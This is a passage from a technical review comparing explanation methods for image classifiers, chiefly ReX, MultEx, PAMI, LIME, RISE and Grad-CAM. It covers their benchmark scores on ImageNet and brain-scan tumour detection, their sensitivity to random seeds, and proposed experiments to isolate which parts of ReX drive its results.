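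The average MultEx set covered about 8% of the image, compared with 14% for SAG. SAG's fixed grid probably contributes to this difference, because SAG can only add or remove whole cells, each covering 2% of the image. MultEx took about 15 seconds per image and SAG about 10. The comparison doesn't show whether random partitions are better than a fixed grid, because the two methods also differ in how they search and what they use as a mask, and SAG requires access to gradients.

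### Deletion scores

The MultEx counts also allow a rough check of the argument that images with several sufficient sets, such as the starfish photograph, get poor deletion scores even from a good ranking. With ResNet50, MultEx found at least two non-overlapping sufficient sets in 92% of ImageNet images, so such images are common.

The scores for ViT are harder to explain this way. MultEx found only one sufficient set in 69% of the images, which should make deletion a fairer test. Yet Chockler and colleagues report that both LIME and RISE had better deletion scores than ReX on ViT in all four collections. On ImageNet, the scores were 0.167 for LIME, 0.166 for RISE and 0.202 for ReX, where lower is better. LIME also had better insertion scores on this network. Many of these images may have other sufficient sets that overlap with the first, which MultEx didn't count in this test. The explanation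 would be more convincing if ReX did well on deletion for images with only one set, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

A low deletion score doesn't always mean a ranking is good. GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values from gradients, had the lowest score for ResNet50 on ImageNet, at 0.098, but its sufficient sets covered 29% of the image on average, almost nine times as much as ReX's. Gradient-based rankings tend to be scattered, and removing scattered pixels can disrupt a network's output even when few of those pixels matter individually.

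### PAMI and its two versions

PAMI averages over 20 segmentations instead of random partitions. Shi and colleagues tested it on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and on 1,000 each from VOC2007 and COCO, whose pictures often show several objects. They measured insertion and how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the correct object, a test known as the pointing game.

| Method | ImageNet, pointing | ImageNet, insertion | VOC2007, pointing | VOC2007, insertion | COCO, pointing | COCO, insertion |
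|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAMI, segmentations | 92.3% | 0.60 | 87.9% | 0.72 | 56.9% | 0.33 |
| PAMI, sliding window | 89.2% | 0.56 | 75.0% | 0.61 | 48.2% | 0.27 |
| RISE | 91.6% | 0.55 | 82.4% | 0.69 | 57.0% | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM | 93.2% | 0.52 | 87.5% | 0.57 | 58.0% | 0.27 |
| Always the image centre | 82.0% | – | 70.8% | – | 26.0% | – |

PAMI with segmentations does about as well as the best competitors in the pointing game and clearly beats them in insertion on two of the three collections. The pointing game is easy on ImageNet, where choosing the centre of the image succeeds 82% of the time. The insertion test also favours PAMI somewhat, because it starts from an image with the same blur that PAMI uses as its mask.

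The sliding window also averages over many positions, but does worse on every measure. This suggests that averaging doesn't make up for unsuitable regions. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the regions, because the version with segmentations also covers several scales and repeats the procedure on its own map.

Shi and colleagues used only example images to compare maps from a single segmentation algorithm with the average over all four. In these examples, the averaged maps separate the objects from the background more clearly. Insertion scores for the 20 separate maps would have shown how much the average improves on a typical segmentation and whether it beats the best one.

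### Tumours in brain scans

Medical scans are a harder test for methods that rely on colours and edges. *MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) tested five tools on a network that detects tumours in slices of brain scans. The scans came from 110 patients, and a radiologist had outlined the tumours. The test used only the 1,252 slices with a tumour that the network had detected. The tools ran with default settings, except that those using masked images were limited to 2,000 of them.

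The tests measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two regions share, divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap.

| Tool | Overlap with the tumour | Separate areas in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 9.1 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | 12.0 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| RISE | 0.10 | 2.6 |

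LIME's segmentation divided each scan into about 40 regions, most of them too large and anatomically meaningless. Its default mask also fills each region with the region's mean colour, which changed these fairly uniform images little. Occasionally a segment did follow the outline of an irregular tumour, which the other tools all did poorly. ReX avoids LIME's segmentation problem because it doesn't use the scan's edges to place its regions, but the difference in overlap may also come from the mask and the scoring.

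RISE's results show that a fixed set of random masks can produce misleading explanations. Its explanations often highlighted the front of the head, even in slices where the eyes weren't visible. Blake and colleagues used the same seed, and therefore the same masks, for every scan, and found that the masks almost never hid this area. They expect that another seed would move the error elsewhere. But each mask hid about 10% of the image, so if every pixel were equally likely to be hidden, 2,000 masks would hide each one about 200 times, and chance would be unlikely to leave a whole area almost never hidden. The mask generator or its settings may have caused other parts of the image to be hidden more often, in which case a new seed or more masks wouldn't help.

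ReX's low number of separate areas in this study comes partly from how it searched, as well as from its ranking. ReX placed a box over the area with the highest responsibility and looked for an explanation there, while SHAP, RISE and Grad-CAM explanations could use pixels from the whole image. The box also left straight edges in some explanations, cutting off part of the tumour. Blake and colleagues also report that the network sometimes treated eyeballs as signs of cancer, so an accurate explanation of such a decision would score badly.

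### Which part of ReX explains the results

ReX's smaller sets could come mainly from refinement, since only refinement lets a region shrink from a quarter of the image to about 12 pixels.

Apart from the heat maps of the bus, neither the 2021 preprint nor the 2026 paper compares one starting partition with several, and neither reports how well the rankings from different seeds agree. The MultEx and PAMI papers don't include a numerical comparison either. The closest evidence is Sakowicz's finding that more meshes make VRISE's maps more consistent. However, VRISE has no refinement, and greater consistency doesn't prove that a map is more accurate.

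A simple experiment would run ReX with 100 starting partitions on several hundred images and save the map from each partition. Adding up the first 1, 5, 20 or 50 maps would show how the size of the sufficient set and the insertion score change with the number of maps, N, without any further searches. Repeating this with ten seeds would show how well the rankings agree. Agreement should rise almost automatically with N, so it would be more interesting to see whether the rankings also get better.

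More partitions also mean more queries, which might improve the ranking even if the starting partition never changed. To separate these effects, each version of ReX would need the same number of queries. At the rate of the ladybird example, 20 starting partitions use about 2,200:

| Version | Starting partitions | What happens after the first split |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ReX | 20 different ones | Normal refinement |
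| Repeated start | The same one 20 times | Normal refinement, with new random cuts each time |
| Wider search | One | Refinement of more passing images, until the queries run out |
| No refinement | About 157 different ones | Nothing |

If changing the starting partition matters, standard ReX should beat the version that repeats the same starting partition. The wider search would show whether one partition can do as well with the whole budget, and the version without refinement would show how much averaging achieves alone. Running all four versions on 500 images with ten seeds would take about 44 million queries, far fewer than Pihlgren and Främling used.

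The final sets should also be tested with a mask value that ReX didn't use in its search. Another useful test would use a network whose relevant pixels are known, like the hand-built one in *AttributionLab*. Averaging LIME over 20 random partitions, again with the same number of queries, would show how much of ReX's lead LIME could close through averaging alone.

### Studies that rely on these rankings

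Other research already uses ReX to draw conclusions about classifiers. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, presented in 2025 at the vision conference ICCV, measured the size of the sufficient sets of 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters, needed 5.6% of the image on average, while three older Inception networks needed between 24% and 25%. The sets were about 2.6 percentage points larger for incorrect classifications than for correct ones.

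The choice of partitions is unlikely to explain differences as large as the one between EVA and Inception, especially in averages over 1,000 images. The study notes that these differences may partly reflect how well each network handles masked images. It also suggests that very small sets could be a sign of overfitting.

The conclusions about location are less secure. The study compared the most accurate network from each of five families, found average Dice coefficients between 0.14 and 0.30, and presents this as evidence that the networks rely on different pixels. All runs used the same seed, so the study did not measure how much two ReX runs on the same network would differ. MultEx found an average of between three and four non-overlapping sufficient sets per image for ResNet50. If two of these sets have similar scores, a new seed could change which one ReX returns, so two runs on the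 same network could also have a low Dice coefficient. Running ReX on each network with a second seed would provide a baseline for the comparison between networks.

*3D ReX* applies the method to brain scans of stroke patients. It makes one cut along each of two randomly chosen spatial axes, which gives four blocks. Cutting along all three axes would give eight blocks and up to 256 combinations. The network being explained was 97% accurate on test scans, but the paper shows an explanation for only one patient and has no large numerical evaluation. With a mask value of 0, the explanations were close to the stroke damage. Masking with patches from a healthy scan highlighted a different part of the brain, and masking with the mean intensity gave no interpretable result.

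The most recent application, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (September 2026), uses explanations to look for the smallest change that makes a network detect a disease in a scan it had classified as healthy. The method finds the most similar scan that the network classified as diseased and looks up its ReX explanation. It then shifts a small area of the healthy scan step by step towards the pixel values in that explanation until the label changes.

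The best version used explanations whose pixels are enough to produce the label and change it when masked. It succeeded for 85% of 560 brain images and 67% of 277 skin images within fairly strict limits on how much the picture could change. Image-generating networks succeeded more often on the skin images when larger changes were allowed, but they sometimes replaced most of the picture.

The paper calls the procedure deterministic, which is true once the ReX explanations are in the database. But those explanations come from random partitions, so a database built with another seed could lead to different changes. It isn't clear how much this matters, because the method uses only the explanation's pixel values and central position, not the full ranking. The tests also lack a control with randomly chosen pixels from the diseased scan, so it is hard to tell whether the method succeeds because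 ReX found the right pixels or because many pixels from a similar diseased scan would have worked.
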